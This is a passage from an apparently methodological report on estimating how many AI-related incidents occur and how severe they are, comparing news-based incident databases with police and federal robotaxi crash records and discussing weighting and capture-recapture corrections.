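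Phase agreement is limited in a similar way. The news-based series had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so those months were classed as "no evidenced occurrence". The California series had no months in that phase, so the two could agree in at most 39 months, or 46%. They agreed in 13, compared with about eight expected by chance. That is a little better than the kappa suggests, but the numbers are too small to show that the database contains a useful signal.

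The paper's dates are inconsistent too. It gives the comparison period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but counts 85. The percentages fit 85, since 13 out of 85 is 15.3% and no whole number of months out of 74 gives that figure. Eighty-five months ending in February 2025 would start in February 2018, the month before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The paper also gives California's monthly range as 0 to 22 collisions, but says every month had at least one. These errors probably don't change the main conclusion, but the exact figures need checking before anyone reuses them.

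Reporting delays make incident counts for the latest months unreliable, as they do in NHTSA's files. News reports about autonomous-vehicle incidents appeared an average of 170 days after the incident. The delay curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted implies a median of only about 17 days, so most reports come quickly and a few come years later, perhaps because of a lawsuit or an anniversary. For deepfake incidents since 2021, the median delay was one day. A recent fall in vehicle incidents could therefore reflect late reports, but delays this short would not explain a fall in deepfake incidents.

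Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should read the incidents instead of relying on counts. They demonstrated this by using the news-based entries to identify Waymo's first recorded incident in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion there in 2022 and its withdrawal after the dragging incident in 2023. This is a sensible way to use the database, but the same team had already analyzed California's collision data, so the demonstration doesn't show that experts without those data would have reached the same conclusions.

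### Differences between countries and outlets

Which harms seem most common also depends on whose news an analyst reads. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers English-language articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used a language model to find 12,385 articles that described negative effects and to sort those effects into seven categories, with some articles falling into several.

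| Type of harm | Highest share of articles | Lowest share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | South Africa, 44.6% | Israel, 25.1% |
| Malicious use | Australia, 38.6% | United States, 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | Israel, 25.9% | India, 15.5% |
| Misinformation | Australia, 21.9% | Israel, 15.4% |

These gaps may partly reflect real differences in how people use AI and whom it harms. Comparing American outlets is more revealing, because they mostly report on the same country. Malicious use appeared in 43% of the articles from outlets rated right-biased and 36% of those from left-biased outlets. For discrimination and toxic content, the shares were 36% and 25%. Right-biased outlets gave less attention than the others to socioeconomic and environmental harm.

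Outlets also sometimes used the same label for different harms. Some right-biased outlets described discrimination by chatbots that were unfair to conservatives, while left-biased outlets described discrimination by mortgage software that rejected people of color. An analyst who counted both as "discrimination" would be combining very different harms.

The study has no independent record of harm, so it can't show which outlets were most accurate. It also covers articles about risks in general, including predictions, not just incidents. The researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they tried to collect, partly because of paywalls, so free websites are overrepresented. Problems such as overreliance on AI and unsafe use got the least coverage, about 9% of articles, but the data end before much of the coverage of chatbot deaths.

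Two outlets in one place can also choose different incidents of the same kind. Of the 611 fatal crashes that Flemish television covered, 498 appeared on the commercial channel, 281 on the public channel, and only 168 on both. A database that monitored only the public channel would have missed more than half of the fatal crashes that made the news. Adding a newspaper or a language to an AI incident database's sources can similarly increase its count, so analysts need to know when the sources changed.

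### What news adds to official files

News coverage includes harms that no reporting rule covers. The AI Incident Database contained 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, nearly four times its number of autonomous-vehicle incidents. No regulator counts deepfake incidents relative to the number of people using the tools, so news coverage may be the only record available, even though it is biased. News stories have also described a case that crash reports would never include, in which facial recognition software wrongly identified a woman as a carjacking suspect and police arrested her while she was eight months pregnant.

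Journalists can also uncover harms that companies or governments have reasons to keep quiet. Allaham and colleagues cite the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm. In cases like this, reporters help people notice the harm and connect it to the software, rather than only choosing among known incidents.

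Official files have gaps that news can fill, even when reporting is mandatory. Macmillan and colleagues found that the *Evening Standard* had reported the deaths of six cyclists and motorcyclists who were missing from the police data. In Flanders, about 11% of the television news items had no matching police record, usually because the crash was missing from the police file, though all the items about fatal crashes had a match. Abraham and colleagues suggest checking industry reports against independent AI databases, as NHTSA already does with news stories. This would work only if regulators required reports that someone could compare with the news.

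Mengesha and colleagues treat the number of harms in news-based databases as a lower limit on the true number. This holds only after someone has removed duplicates and checked that each harm happened and that AI contributed to it. How far the count falls below the true number also varies widely. For example, counting cyclists' deaths from the local newspaper would have given the correct total in Bristol and Cambridge, but would have missed 94% of them in London in the early 1990s.

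## Judging how severe each recorded incident was

Police officers judge how severe a crash was at the roadside, and company staff do so when they file a federal crash report. For news databases, a volunteer or a language model judges severity from whatever a journalist wrote. All of them make mistakes, and the mistakes are often biased in one direction.

### Police codes and hospital diagnoses

Burdett, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Accuracy of “Serious Injury” Reporting*, compared police codes in Wisconsin with hospital data. For each person they had the KABCO letter from the crash report and a medical score for the worst injury, from 1 (minor) to 6 (fatal). They counted a score of 3 or more as serious. These are the 2017 figures for people who survived:

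| Police code | People | Medical score 1 or 2 | Medical score 3 or more | Share with a serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, suspected serious | 2,610 | 1,631 | 979 | 37.5% |
| B, suspected minor | 8,049 | 7,726 | 323 | 4.0% |
| C, possible | 6,092 | 5,995 | 97 | 1.6% |
| O, none apparent | 3,602 | 3,583 | 19 | 0.5% |

Police gave code A to 2,610 people, but only 1,418 people in the table had a medically serious injury, so the police count was 84% too high. Police also gave codes B, C or O to 439 people who had a serious injury, or 31% of all those seriously injured. Burdett and colleagues report an underestimation rate of only 2.5% because they divide those 439 people by everyone coded B, C or O, a much larger group.

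Officers aren't to blame for much of the overcount, because they can follow the national guideline exactly and still overestimate an injury. The guideline counts a broken arm or leg as A, but the medical scale measures the threat to life, so a broken leg often scores only 2. Leg injuries made up 38% of the overestimated cases in 2017. Another 18% were injuries to the face, which can bleed heavily without being dangerous. Most of the serious injuries that police missed were to the legs, chest or head.

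Clearer definitions alone probably won't make police injury codes accurate. Wisconsin adopted the current definition of A in 2017, after more than 1,000 hours of sessions for the people who would train its officers. The share of A codes given to people with only a minor injury fell from 35% to 26%. But the share given to people with a minor or moderate injury was 62.5%, close to the previous eight years' average of 63.7%. *Evaluation of Law Enforcement Agency Injury Severity Assessments*, a later study of Wisconsin, found no significant effect from the new definitions, either immediately or over time.

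The Wisconsin figures cover only people with hospital or transport records. People coded A who never saw a doctor are missing from the table, which may be why Wang's national estimate of the share of people coded A who had a minor injury or none (37%) is higher than Wisconsin's (26%). For the same reason, the true share of serious injuries among people coded C or O is probably lower than the table shows.

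Error rates also differ between countries. A review by the National Academies cites studies from France and Hong Kong that used medical scores combining a person's worst injuries. In France, police classed 80% of the most badly injured group as serious, but only 46% of people with scores from 9 to 15, a range that starts at a single serious injury. In Hong Kong, police classed 95% of people scoring 16 or more as serious, and 20% of those scoring lower. An analyst therefore shouldn't use Wisconsin's error rates to correct a file from elsewhere.

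Timing causes errors too. Under the guideline, which the Utah Highway Safety Office reproduces, officers use the latest information they have when they complete the report. They change the code afterward if the person dies within 30 days. If a doctor finds a brain injury the next morning and the patient survives, the code on the crash report may still be C.

### The federal file's own injury scale

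Companies that report under the Standing General Order classify injury severity as Fatality, Serious, Moderate, Minor, No Injuries Reported or Unknown, rather than using KABCO. The first five levels resemble K, A, B, C and O but aren't all equivalent to them, because NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), the data dictionary for the public files, defines the middle levels mainly by treatment.

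| Federal level | Definition before June 2025 | KABCO code it resembles | What the police code depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Serious injuries that required hospitalization or emergency treatment | A | A listed injury, such as a broken leg |
| Moderate | The person sought other medical treatment | B | A lesser injury visible at the scene |
| Minor | A possible injury that didn't require treatment | C | A possible injury that someone reports or claims |

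Suppose a passenger goes to an emergency room with a sore neck. Police would probably code the injury as C. On the federal form, Moderate excludes emergency treatment and Minor is for injuries that need no treatment, so the injury would be recorded as Serious, although that doesn't fit well either. An analyst who relabeled Serious as A would therefore put this sore neck in the same category as a broken leg. If a passenger with a cut forehead refused treatment, the injury would be B on the police scale and Minor on the federal form.

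According to Waymo, the June 2025 amendment split each injury level into "with hospitalization" and "without hospitalization", and the first includes emergency treatment. A sore neck that gets emergency treatment can now be labeled "Minor with hospitalization". Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a federal record republished on a robotaxi-tracking website, has this label. It describes a collision between an SUV and a stopped Waymo car, after which someone went to a hospital.

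Under the old definitions, that injury might have counted as Serious. A fall in Serious injuries after June 2025 could therefore result from the change in labels. The closest match to the old Serious category is probably the total of all nonfatal injuries "with hospitalization", although nobody knows how strictly companies applied the old definitions.

Crashes marked "Unknown" can also involve injuries. When Waymo first published its safety data in September 2024, it counted a crash as an injury crash only if the form gave a level of injury. After feedback from readers, it began checking the reports marked "Unknown" and found four earlier crashes in which someone had reported an injury. A fifth crash had no injuries on file until Waymo submitted a revised report.

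Waymo says its updated report on an August 2025 crash in San Francisco changed only the severity, to a minor injury (Platform Aeronaut, *Report 30270-11488*). Anyone still using the initial report has the wrong severity for that crash.

Even with complete facts, two people can reasonably choose different severity codes. In one case, a minibike rider fell off and had minor injuries, and the minibike tumbled into the path of a Waymo car. Waymo's federal report gave "No Injuries Reported", because the impact with its car hadn't hurt anyone. Waymo later counted the case as an injury crash in its own data, because police files include any injury in the sequence of events. Counting the injury is right for a comparison with human drivers, but "No Injuries Reported" is better for estimating how many people automated cars injure.

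### Tow trucks

A tow is a reasonable sign of a severe crash for private cars, because their owners rarely pay for a tow truck if they can drive home. It is a poor sign for robotaxis, because operators also tow cars with trivial damage. Jang gives this as the reason that only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159.

Jang argues that damage can't explain this difference, because the automated car is usually the stationary one that another vehicle hits. NHTSA's *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* supports this premise. It reports that the car was stopped in about 60% of crashes that happened while the automated system was on. The argument isn't conclusive, since a hard hit from behind can disable a stationary car, but damage alone seems unlikely to produce a ratio of five to one.

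Depending on which tows count as severe, an analyst could conclude from the same crash data that robotaxis are unusually prone to severe sideswipes or unusually good at avoiding them. If any tow makes a crash severe, sideswipes between vehicles going the same way make up 2.2 times as large a share of severe driverless crashes as of severe human-driven ones. If only a tow of the other vehicle counts, the ratio is 0.34.

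Counting only the other vehicle's tow is safer, but it can understate the severity of single-vehicle crashes. A robotaxi that hits a pole has no crash partner, so even if the car is wrecked, the crash counts as severe only if someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. In the collision between the SUV and the stopped Waymo car, only the Waymo car needed a tow, and neither vehicle's airbags deployed. That crash is severe under the looser rule, but under the stricter one it depends on whether the injury was a B or a C, which the federal label doesn't specify.

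### Empty cars

The federal form has no field for the number of people in the car. Jang instead used the question about seat belts, where one of the possible answers is "No Passengers in Vehicle". NHTSA's *Incident Report Form* defines this answer as an unoccupied vehicle. Companies chose it in 52% of driverless crashes and 3% of crashes with a human supervisor, so it seems to identify empty cars. Teoh and colleagues used the same field and found that 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in their study (48%) were empty.

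Jang estimates that empty cars explain 42% of the injury gap between human and driverless crashes. Leaving out the empty cars narrows the gap from 37.5 percentage points to 21.8, a drop of 15.7 points, which is 42% of 37.5.

The 42% is a rough figure. Only 80 of the driverless cars had passengers, so the true injury share for occupied cars could be anywhere from about 33% to 55%. Jang also points out that a car with a passenger is on a paid trip, and may take different routes at different times and speeds from an empty car on its way to a pickup. Some of the difference between empty and occupied cars may therefore come from these differences in driving rather than from the presence of a passenger.

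Researchers disagree about whether to remove this effect. Teoh and colleagues call it a "statistical bias", but accept that exposing fewer people to injury could count as a benefit to the population.

An empty robotaxi has no occupants who could be hurt in a crash. This is a real advantage when estimating how many people get hurt, but it distorts comparisons of how well robotaxis drive. If a van runs into the back of an empty robotaxi and an identical van hits a family car just as hard, the robotaxi will probably have the better injury record, though it drove no better. In the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 25 of the 31 involving empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 involving occupied ones.

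The advantage is smaller than the rate per mile suggests, however, because nobody benefits directly from the miles a robotaxi drives empty. Suppose a car drives three miles to pick up a passenger and then takes her five miles. The IIHS study reports 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. At those rates, a million such trips would involve about 2.2 injury crashes, and about 7.5 if the passengers drove the five miles themselves. The reduction is 70% per trip, compared with 81% per mile.

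Teoh and colleagues warn that robotaxis could reduce or reverse the population benefit by adding traffic. At these rates, robotaxis would have to drive more than five times as far as the cars they replaced before injury crashes increased. This estimate excludes any crashes that the extra traffic causes among other drivers, but a reversal still looks unlikely.

Removing empty cars from a crash rate would require separate mileage for cars with and without passengers, which isn't available for Waymo or human drivers.

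Severity can also be judged by the impact instead of the injury. Waymo estimates how much each vehicle's speed changes during a collision. This change strongly predicts injury and doesn't depend on how many people are inside. Ordinary police files don't record it, so it is hard to use in a comparison with human drivers.

### What companies leave out of their narratives

Jang used a language model to classify crashes as reportable or not from their narratives, with instructions to count a crash as reportable if it involved any injury, airbag deployment or police attendance. The model's input excluded the form's coded fields for these facts, so Jang could check its answers against those fields.

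| Fact recorded in the coded fields | Crashes | Judged not reportable | Narrative never mentioned the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 241 | 20 | 18 |
| Airbag deployed | 112 | 20 | 20 |
| Police agency named | 512 | 240 | 237 |

The model misread the text in only five of these cases. In nearly all the others, including the 17.9% of airbag crashes that it judged not reportable, the company had left the fact out of the narrative, so a better model would make the same mistakes.

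Jang concludes that the model's count of reportable crashes is a lower bound. This is mostly right, but the model's sensitivity to irrelevant wording could also raise the count.

The narratives also affected which car the model identified as the one that hit the other. In 26 crashes, the damage locations on the form indicated that the automated car was the striking vehicle. The model classified it that way in only seven, even though it was instructed to go by the points of contact and ignore fault. This can happen without companies lying, because someone describing a crash from the robotaxi's side will naturally write about what the other driver did.

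Jang found that the model's injury codes matched the form 98% of the time, but could make this comparison for only 623 of 2,653 reports. The company also filled in the form, so a match doesn't prove that either answer is true.

### Accepting only what survives every definition

Jang's remedy is to repeat each comparison under every reasonable definition of a reportable crash and accept a difference only if it appears in all of them. Three of the five definitions use injuries and airbags and differ in whether they count any tow, only the other vehicle's tow, or no tows. The other two use the language model's ratings, with and without the "maybe" cases. A sixth version reweights the human crashes so that their conditions resemble those in which automated cars drive.

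Jang runs all six versions twice because companies define "driverless" differently. Waymo enters "None" as the type of operator, but Cruise listed a remote operator. Selecting only crashes marked "None" gives 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. An analyst could easily mistake this for a sample of the whole industry.

Two differences in crash type hold in all 12 versions. Driverless cars have relatively few single-vehicle crashes and relatively few in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic. With remote operators included, the share of single-vehicle crashes is 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, and the share of turning crashes is 0.23 to 0.46 times. The apparently higher shares of backing crashes and sideswipes don't hold in all 12 versions.

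This protects well against choosing whichever definition gives the more exciting result, but it can't remove an error that all the definitions share. Every version uses reports that companies wrote and crash types that the same language model assigned, and the model matched the form's crash type only 74% of the time. For single-vehicle crashes, Jang could show that the model's errors made the difference look smaller than it was. The form has no field that identifies turning crashes, so the finding about them is less secure.

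The test can also reject a real difference, either because a single definition is bad or because the strict definitions leave few crashes to analyze.

Depending on which tows count as severe, 43%, 16% or 13% of Jang's 2,450 incidents were severe. No single figure should be called the severity share, but under all three definitions, most of the reported crashes were not severe.

### Scoring news stories with a language model

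News stories about deepfakes or wrongful arrests have no structured data to check the text against, such as the airbag field in a crash report. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to read the reports in the AI Incident Database, classify each incident and score the severity of its harm in ten categories, where 1 means negligible harm. It also shows users the level of confidence in each classification.

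The MIT AI Risk Repository compared the model's classifications with a consensus of human experts. It found that the model agreed with the consensus about as well as two experts working independently agree with each other. It lists the article about this work as forthcoming. The developers also spot-checked the results and used the mistakes they found to improve the tool. They warn that some classifications will still be wrong and that any trend needs further checking.

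Without the agreement rates, it is hard to know how reassuring the comparison is. Two experts might agree on 95% of incidents or on 60%, and a model that agreed with experts as often as they agree with each other would be much more useful in the first case. The test should also use incidents that weren't used to improve the tool, or it will overstate how well the tool works.

Overall agreement can be high even if a model misses every severe case. Only one incident in the tracker has a score above 1 for direct environmental damage. A program that gave every incident a 1 in that category would match the tracker on all the others but never detect environmental damage. The most useful figure would be how often the model and the experts agree, in each category, on incidents that the model or the experts rated serious.

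Experts and models also read the same news stories, so they can agree and both be wrong. If a journalist leaves out an injury, both will miss it, just as Jang's model gave the wrong answer when companies didn't mention an airbag.

According to the tracker, toxic and malicious content has become more harmful over the past seven years, with fewer incidents scored as negligible each year. This could be a real change, but the same pattern could appear if reporters lost interest in mild cases as they became common.

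### Unknown severity and harm that never happened

Editors of the AI Incident Database often can't tell how severe an incident was. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that some facts, such as how many people a system affected, are unavailable to the public. Other facts are unattainable. A company may never have kept the relevant logs, and nobody can observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Mandatory reporting would help only with the unavailable facts.

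Paeth and colleagues recommend recording the uncertainty openly. One set of labels in the database, which covered 188 incidents when they wrote, marks technical facts about a failure as either known or potential. It also records the passage from the news story and the annotator's reasoning, so another person can check the decision or change it when new facts emerge. Severity scores could use the same system.

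The final estimate should also account for unknown cases. Suppose a database has 100 incidents, of which 10 were serious, 60 were not and 30 are unknown. The serious share is somewhere between 10% and 40%. Dropping the unknown cases gives 14%, which looks precise but assumes that they were serious as often as the known cases.

Some entries describe harm that could have happened but didn't. The AI Incident Database includes "near harm" events, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. It has a separate category for "issues", where an AI system could cause harm but nobody has detected any yet. Its editors plan to align this category with what the OECD calls hazards. Studying near misses can help prevent accidents, but an analyst counting injuries has to leave them out.

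Mengesha and colleagues show how easily actual and potential harm get mixed. They used a language model to find incidents from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Of the 12 matching entries, six described individual people, three described safety tests and three were composite stories about many users. The tests were evidence that the chatbots might harm someone, not that they had harmed a user.

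It may be impossible to tell whether an intangible harm, such as discrimination or damage to public debate, happened at all. Paeth and colleagues give the example of YouTube recommending videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. It isn't clear that any particular viewer was harmed, though the effect on society could be serious. When they worked with another set of labels, which separates tangible from intangible harm, better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but never removed it, partly because people bring different cultural and personal experiences to the task.

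A severity score needs a separate count of victims. The Dutch child benefits scandal is one entry in the database, although it harmed thousands of families and some children ended up in foster care. A coder could give it the same top score as an incident that ruined one person's life.

### One crash and two coders

Teoh and colleagues mention a crash in which a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Two hypothetical coders read only this description and score it on an invented scale: 1 for negligible harm, 2 for an injury that needs no treatment, 3 for one that needs treatment, 4 for lasting harm and 5 for death.

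| Decision | First coder | Second coder |
|---|---|---|
| What does "minor injuries" mean? | Bruises that needed no treatment: 2 | A child hit by a car would get medical treatment: 3 |
| Does possible harm count? | No | Yes, the child could have died: 5 |
| Was there psychological harm? | Nobody reported any: 1 | The child must have been frightened: 2 |
| Overall score | 2 | 5 |

Both coders followed the scale and read the story correctly. Most of their disagreement comes from the second row, and the database could prevent it by asking for separate scores for the harm that happened and the harm that was possible. Both coders would probably give the possible harm a 5. For psychological harm, they should both enter "unknown", because the description doesn't mention it. They would still disagree about whether the physical injury is a 2 or a 3, which only the child's medical records could settle.

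## Correcting an estimate for incidents that are missing

Even if coders agreed on the severity of every recorded incident, the estimate would still leave out the unrecorded ones. Weighting is the easiest correction to try for road crashes, because researchers have already published reporting rates.

### Weighting by the reporting probability

Suppose a quarter of minor-injury crashes enter a file. Each one on file then stands for four that happened, so the analyst counts it four times. For an incident of severity s with reporting probability r(s):

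weight = 1 ÷ r(s)

Adding up the weights at each severity level gives the estimated number of incidents at that level. This applies the selection formula in reverse, as did the earlier correction of a police file's injury share from 30% to 20%.

*Investigating the Effects of Sample Size, Model Misspecification and Underreporting* (Ye, 2011) tested weighting on three models that predict a crash's severity from facts such as the speed limit or whether the driver was tired. The multinomial logit model treats severity levels as separate categories, while the ordered probit model treats them as steps on one scale. The mixed logit model also uses separate categories but lets a factor matter more in some crashes than in others.

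Ye generated 50,000 artificial crashes for each model, so the right answers were known. Ye then deleted 5%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the crashes at the five severity levels and fitted each model with and without weights. The table gives the total error over 100 repetitions, which is the sum of the typical errors in the numbers the model estimates.

| Model | Total error without weights | Total error with correct weights |
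|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | 3.61 | 0.28 |
| Ordered probit | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Mixed logit | 3.90 | 0.75 |

The models estimate different quantities, so only the figures within a row are comparable. Without weights, the multinomial logit model still estimated the effect of the explanatory factor correctly, but it got the constants wrong, which set how common each severity level is. Compared with the level that was missing 70% of its crashes, the level that was missing 5% looked about 3.2 times as common as it should have, as expected from their reporting rates of 30% and 95%. In the mixed logit model, one of the effects was wrong too, at 0.63 instead of 1, and weighting brought it back to 0.99.

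Analysts rarely know the true reporting rates, so Ye also tested wrong ones. After deleting 40% of the crashes at one level, Ye assumed that either 20% or 60% were missing. In every test, the error was smaller than with no weights. Assuming 20% produced less error than assuming 60%, because its weight of 1.25 was closer to the correct weight of 1.67 than the other's 2.5.

Weights can also make an estimate worse. Ye treated a set of real crash records as complete, then deleted a share of the crashes that varied with severity, from 5% of fatal crashes to 75% of damage-only ones. The multinomial logit model's total error was 3.84 without weights and 1.99 with the correct weights. It was 3.27 when Ye weighted only the damage-only crashes and assumed that 50% of them were missing. Weighting only the fatal crashes, even at the correct rate, raised the error from 3.84 to 4.08, because fatal crashes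 were already overrepresented and the weight increased their share further. Ye advises analysts who know little about underreporting rates to weight only the damage-only crashes.

These tests were easier than real use in one respect. Ye deleted crashes at random within each severity level, so the remaining crashes were representative of the deleted ones. Real records omit some groups' injuries more often than others'. In Denmark, police recorded 48% of car occupants' injuries but only 10% of cyclists' injuries, according to figures cited in *Understanding traffic crash under reporting*.

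Suppose 100 car occupants and 100 cyclists are hurt there. The police file contains 48 of the occupants and 10 of the cyclists, or 29% of everyone hurt. Applying a single weight of 1 ÷ 0.29 to both groups gives about 166 occupants and 34 cyclists. That total is right, but it includes far too many occupants and too few cyclists. If cyclists' injuries tend to be worse, the estimated share of severe injuries is wrong too. Giving each group its own weight solves this, provided someone has measured each group's reporting rate.

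Very large weights are a sign that the method is failing. If the press covers 2% of minor injuries, each news story counts as 50 injuries. Two stories give an estimate of 100, with a standard error of about 70. If the reporting probability is zero, weighting can't work because there are no reports to multiply. For example, the federal file has excluded low-damage bumps to stationary robotaxis since June 2025, so no weight can restore them.

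Varying the reporting probability is also useful because it shows how much the estimate depends on it. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) did this for pregnant drivers in police crash reports. Drivers whose reports mentioned a pregnancy had more severe crashes, but the chance that an officer recorded the pregnancy also depended on severity. The researchers tried 81 values for that chance, starting at 2%. The odds ratio, where 1 means no association, ranged from 0.03 to 88. With a range that wide, the researchers were right to make no claim about whether pregnancy is associated with severity.

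### Estimating the total from two lists

If nobody has measured the reporting probability, a second list can provide an estimate of it. Suppose the regulator has n1 incidents, the press has n2, and m of them are on both lists. The regulator therefore has a fraction m ÷ n2 of the press's incidents. If it has the same fraction of all incidents, the total is:

N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

This is known as capture-recapture, because biologists use it to estimate animal populations from the number of marked animals they catch again. In this invented example, the analyst applies it separately to each severity:

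| | Regulator (n1) | Press (n2) | Both (m) | Estimated total (N) | On neither list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 40 | 20 | 16 | 50 | 6 |
| Minor | 300 | 12 | 9 | 400 | 97 |

The estimated serious share is 50 out of 450, or 11%. It is 12% in the regulator's list and 63% in the press's.

Pooling the two severities gives 340 × 32 ÷ 25, or about 435 incidents instead of 450. Serious incidents are more likely to be on both lists, which makes the pooled overlap too large and the estimate too low. The error is small here because the regulator has similar shares of the serious and minor incidents, 80% and 75%. If the regulator had only 100 of the minor incidents, including three of the press's 12, the separate estimates would still be 50 and 400, but pooling would give 140 × 32 ÷ 19, or about 236, just over half the true number.

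The estimate for minor incidents is also fragile because it depends on nine matches. If the analyst overlooked one of them, the estimate would rise from 400 to 450.

#### Why the regulator and the press are not independent

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. This isn't true of NHTSA's list and a list drawn from the press, because news stories count as notice and NHTSA checks companies' filings against them.

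In the example, the press has four serious incidents that the regulator lacks. Suppose NHTSA reads those stories and makes the companies file reports. The regulator now has 44 serious incidents, including all 20 of the press's, and the formula gives 44 × 20 ÷ 20 = 44. The estimate has become worse even though the regulator's file has improved, because it now implies that no serious incidents are missing when six are on neither list. If nearly everything on the shorter list is also on the longer one, the analyst should check whether one list was used to fill in the other before concluding that the record is complete.

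Before comparing the lists, analysts can partly correct for this problem by removing crashes that a company learned about only from the news. The federal form has a field for the source of the report, which might help identify them. But a company could have learned of the same crash later from its own data, and removing it would then make the estimate too high.

Dependence matters less if one of the lists is nearly complete. Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, used an official list from death certificates and a news-based list from the *Guardian* newspaper to estimate how many people US police killed in 2015. They first removed 60 of the newspaper's 1,146 cases because these didn't fit the official definition.

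There were 487 deaths on both lists, 599 only on the newspaper's and 36 only on the official one. This implies that another 44 were on neither, for an estimated total of 1,166. The newspaper's list included 93% of that total and the official list only 45%, mainly because many death certificates didn't mention the police.

Police departments give information to both journalists and the officials who certify deaths, so the two lists may not be independent. Feldman and colleagues repeated the calculation assuming a very strong dependence, taken from research on killings in Syria. The estimate rose only to 1,233, because the news-based list already contained most of the deaths. Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017) note in *Correction* that another team that allowed for dependence had estimated an average of 1,250 deaths a year from older data. News coverage this complete is plausible for killings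 by police but not for minor injuries.

#### Road injuries in Bamako

Sango, Testa and colleagues (2016), in *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa*, applied the method to four months of road injuries in Bamako, the capital of Mali, in 2012. They used a version of the formula that works better when there are few cases:

N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

| Severity | Health facilities | Police | Both | Estimated total | Share in police records |
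|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonserious injury | 3,085 | 1,198 | 490 | 7,535 | 16% |
| Serious injury | 333 | 77 | 56 | 456 | 17% |
| Death | 54 | 57 | 31 | 99 | 58% |
| Severity missing | 115 | 100 | 26 | 433 | 23% |
| All, calculated together | 3,587 | 1,432 | 603 | 8,512 | 17% |

Deaths made up 4.0% of the police records, 1.5% of the health records and about 1.2% of the estimated total. The share of deaths was therefore too high in both sources, especially in the police records.

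The result depended heavily on matching. Software found 400 people who were in both sources, and the researchers found another 203 by hand, mainly by comparing names. Without the matches found by hand, the estimate would have been about 12,800, or 50% higher. False matches, by contrast, make the estimate too low.

The 95% confidence interval for the total was 8,041 to 8,982, but this allows only for chance. Estimating each severity separately and adding the results gives 8,523, almost the same as the overall estimate. Doing the same for each hospital or health center gives 10,322, well outside the interval. Sango and colleagues think the way police handle victims affects where they are treated, which would make the overlap too large and the overall estimate too low. They consider the bias limited, but a change of about a fifth from regrouping the victims suggests that the independence assumption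 has failed.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably wouldn't work as the two lists, mainly because both rely on news coverage. An incident that no journalist covered has almost no chance of being on either list, so the method could at best estimate how many incidents reached the news. Matching incidents between the lists is also difficult. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the two define incidents slightly differently. The OECD's monitor includes some stories that combine several cases, and the AI Incident Database sometimes puts closely related events under one title.

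### Fitting a distribution above the threshold

Two lists can't help with crashes that neither would ever include, such as scrapes below both reporting thresholds. An analyst could instead fit a curve to the recorded crashes and extend it below the threshold. Let f(x) be the distribution of severity among all crashes, and F(c) the fraction of them below the threshold c. The recorded crashes then follow a truncated distribution, which is the part of f(x) above c, scaled up so that its total probability is 1:

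f(x) ÷ (1 − F(c)) for x above c

If n crashes are on file, the estimated total is n ÷ (1 − F(c)).

Suppose a file contains 100 crashes, all with more than $1,000 of damage, and their average damage is $3,000. The analyst assumes an exponential distribution, in which crashes become less common at a constant rate as damage increases. The average damage in all crashes then equals the average amount by which the recorded crashes exceed the threshold, which is $2,000. The fraction of crashes above $1,000 is e^(−1,000 ÷ 2,000), or about 61%, so the estimated total is about 165 crashes, of which about 65 are missing from the file.

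The 100 recorded crashes provide no direct evidence for those 65. Another city could have the same 100 crashes above $1,000 and 900 below it, and its file would be identical. Analysts can check whether the curve fits the data above the threshold, but the estimated number of crashes below it depends entirely on the curve's assumed shape, even if they collect more crashes above it.

Morando's estimate that 77% of certain rear-end crashes were missing has the same weakness, although it uses a gradual reporting curve instead of a sharp threshold. Morando first tested the method on 250 artificial observations that followed exactly the shape the model assumed. The model recovered the true values reasonably well, but five plausible reconstructions added between 229 and 1,111 missing observations. The estimated share of missing cases therefore varied widely, from 48% to 82%, even though the assumed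 shape was correct.

The uncertainty looks much smaller for the real crashes. Morando attributes this to the large amount of data, but the file contained only 572 relevant vehicles, weighted to represent about 1.2 million. The model seems to use the weighted number as its sample size, so the published intervals are probably too narrow.

The choice of curve adds uncertainty that those intervals don't include. Morando's exponential curve assumes that crashes keep getting more common as impacts get milder. If the number instead leveled off below the severity at which half of crashes are recorded, a rough calculation from the fitted values gives about 59% missing instead of 77%. The recorded crashes would look similar either way, because few crashes below that severity are in the file. Morando acknowledges that other combinations of curves could be valid and chose this one partly for simplicity.

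An analyst can test a curve by leaving some of the data out of the fit. In the invented example, the analyst could fit the curve only to crashes above $2,000 and check how well it predicts the number between $1,000 and $2,000. A poor prediction is a good reason to reject the curve, but an accurate one only weakly supports it, because crashes below $1,000 could still follow a different pattern. If two curves pass the test but give very different totals, the analyst should report both totals.

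### Giving a range instead of a single estimate

Bounds avoid assuming a shape. Let u be the fraction of all incidents that are missing and s the serious share of the recorded ones. The recorded incidents contribute (1 − u) × s to the true share. The missing ones contribute nothing if none of them were serious, and u if all of them were. The true share is therefore between:

(1 − u) × s and (1 − u) × s + u

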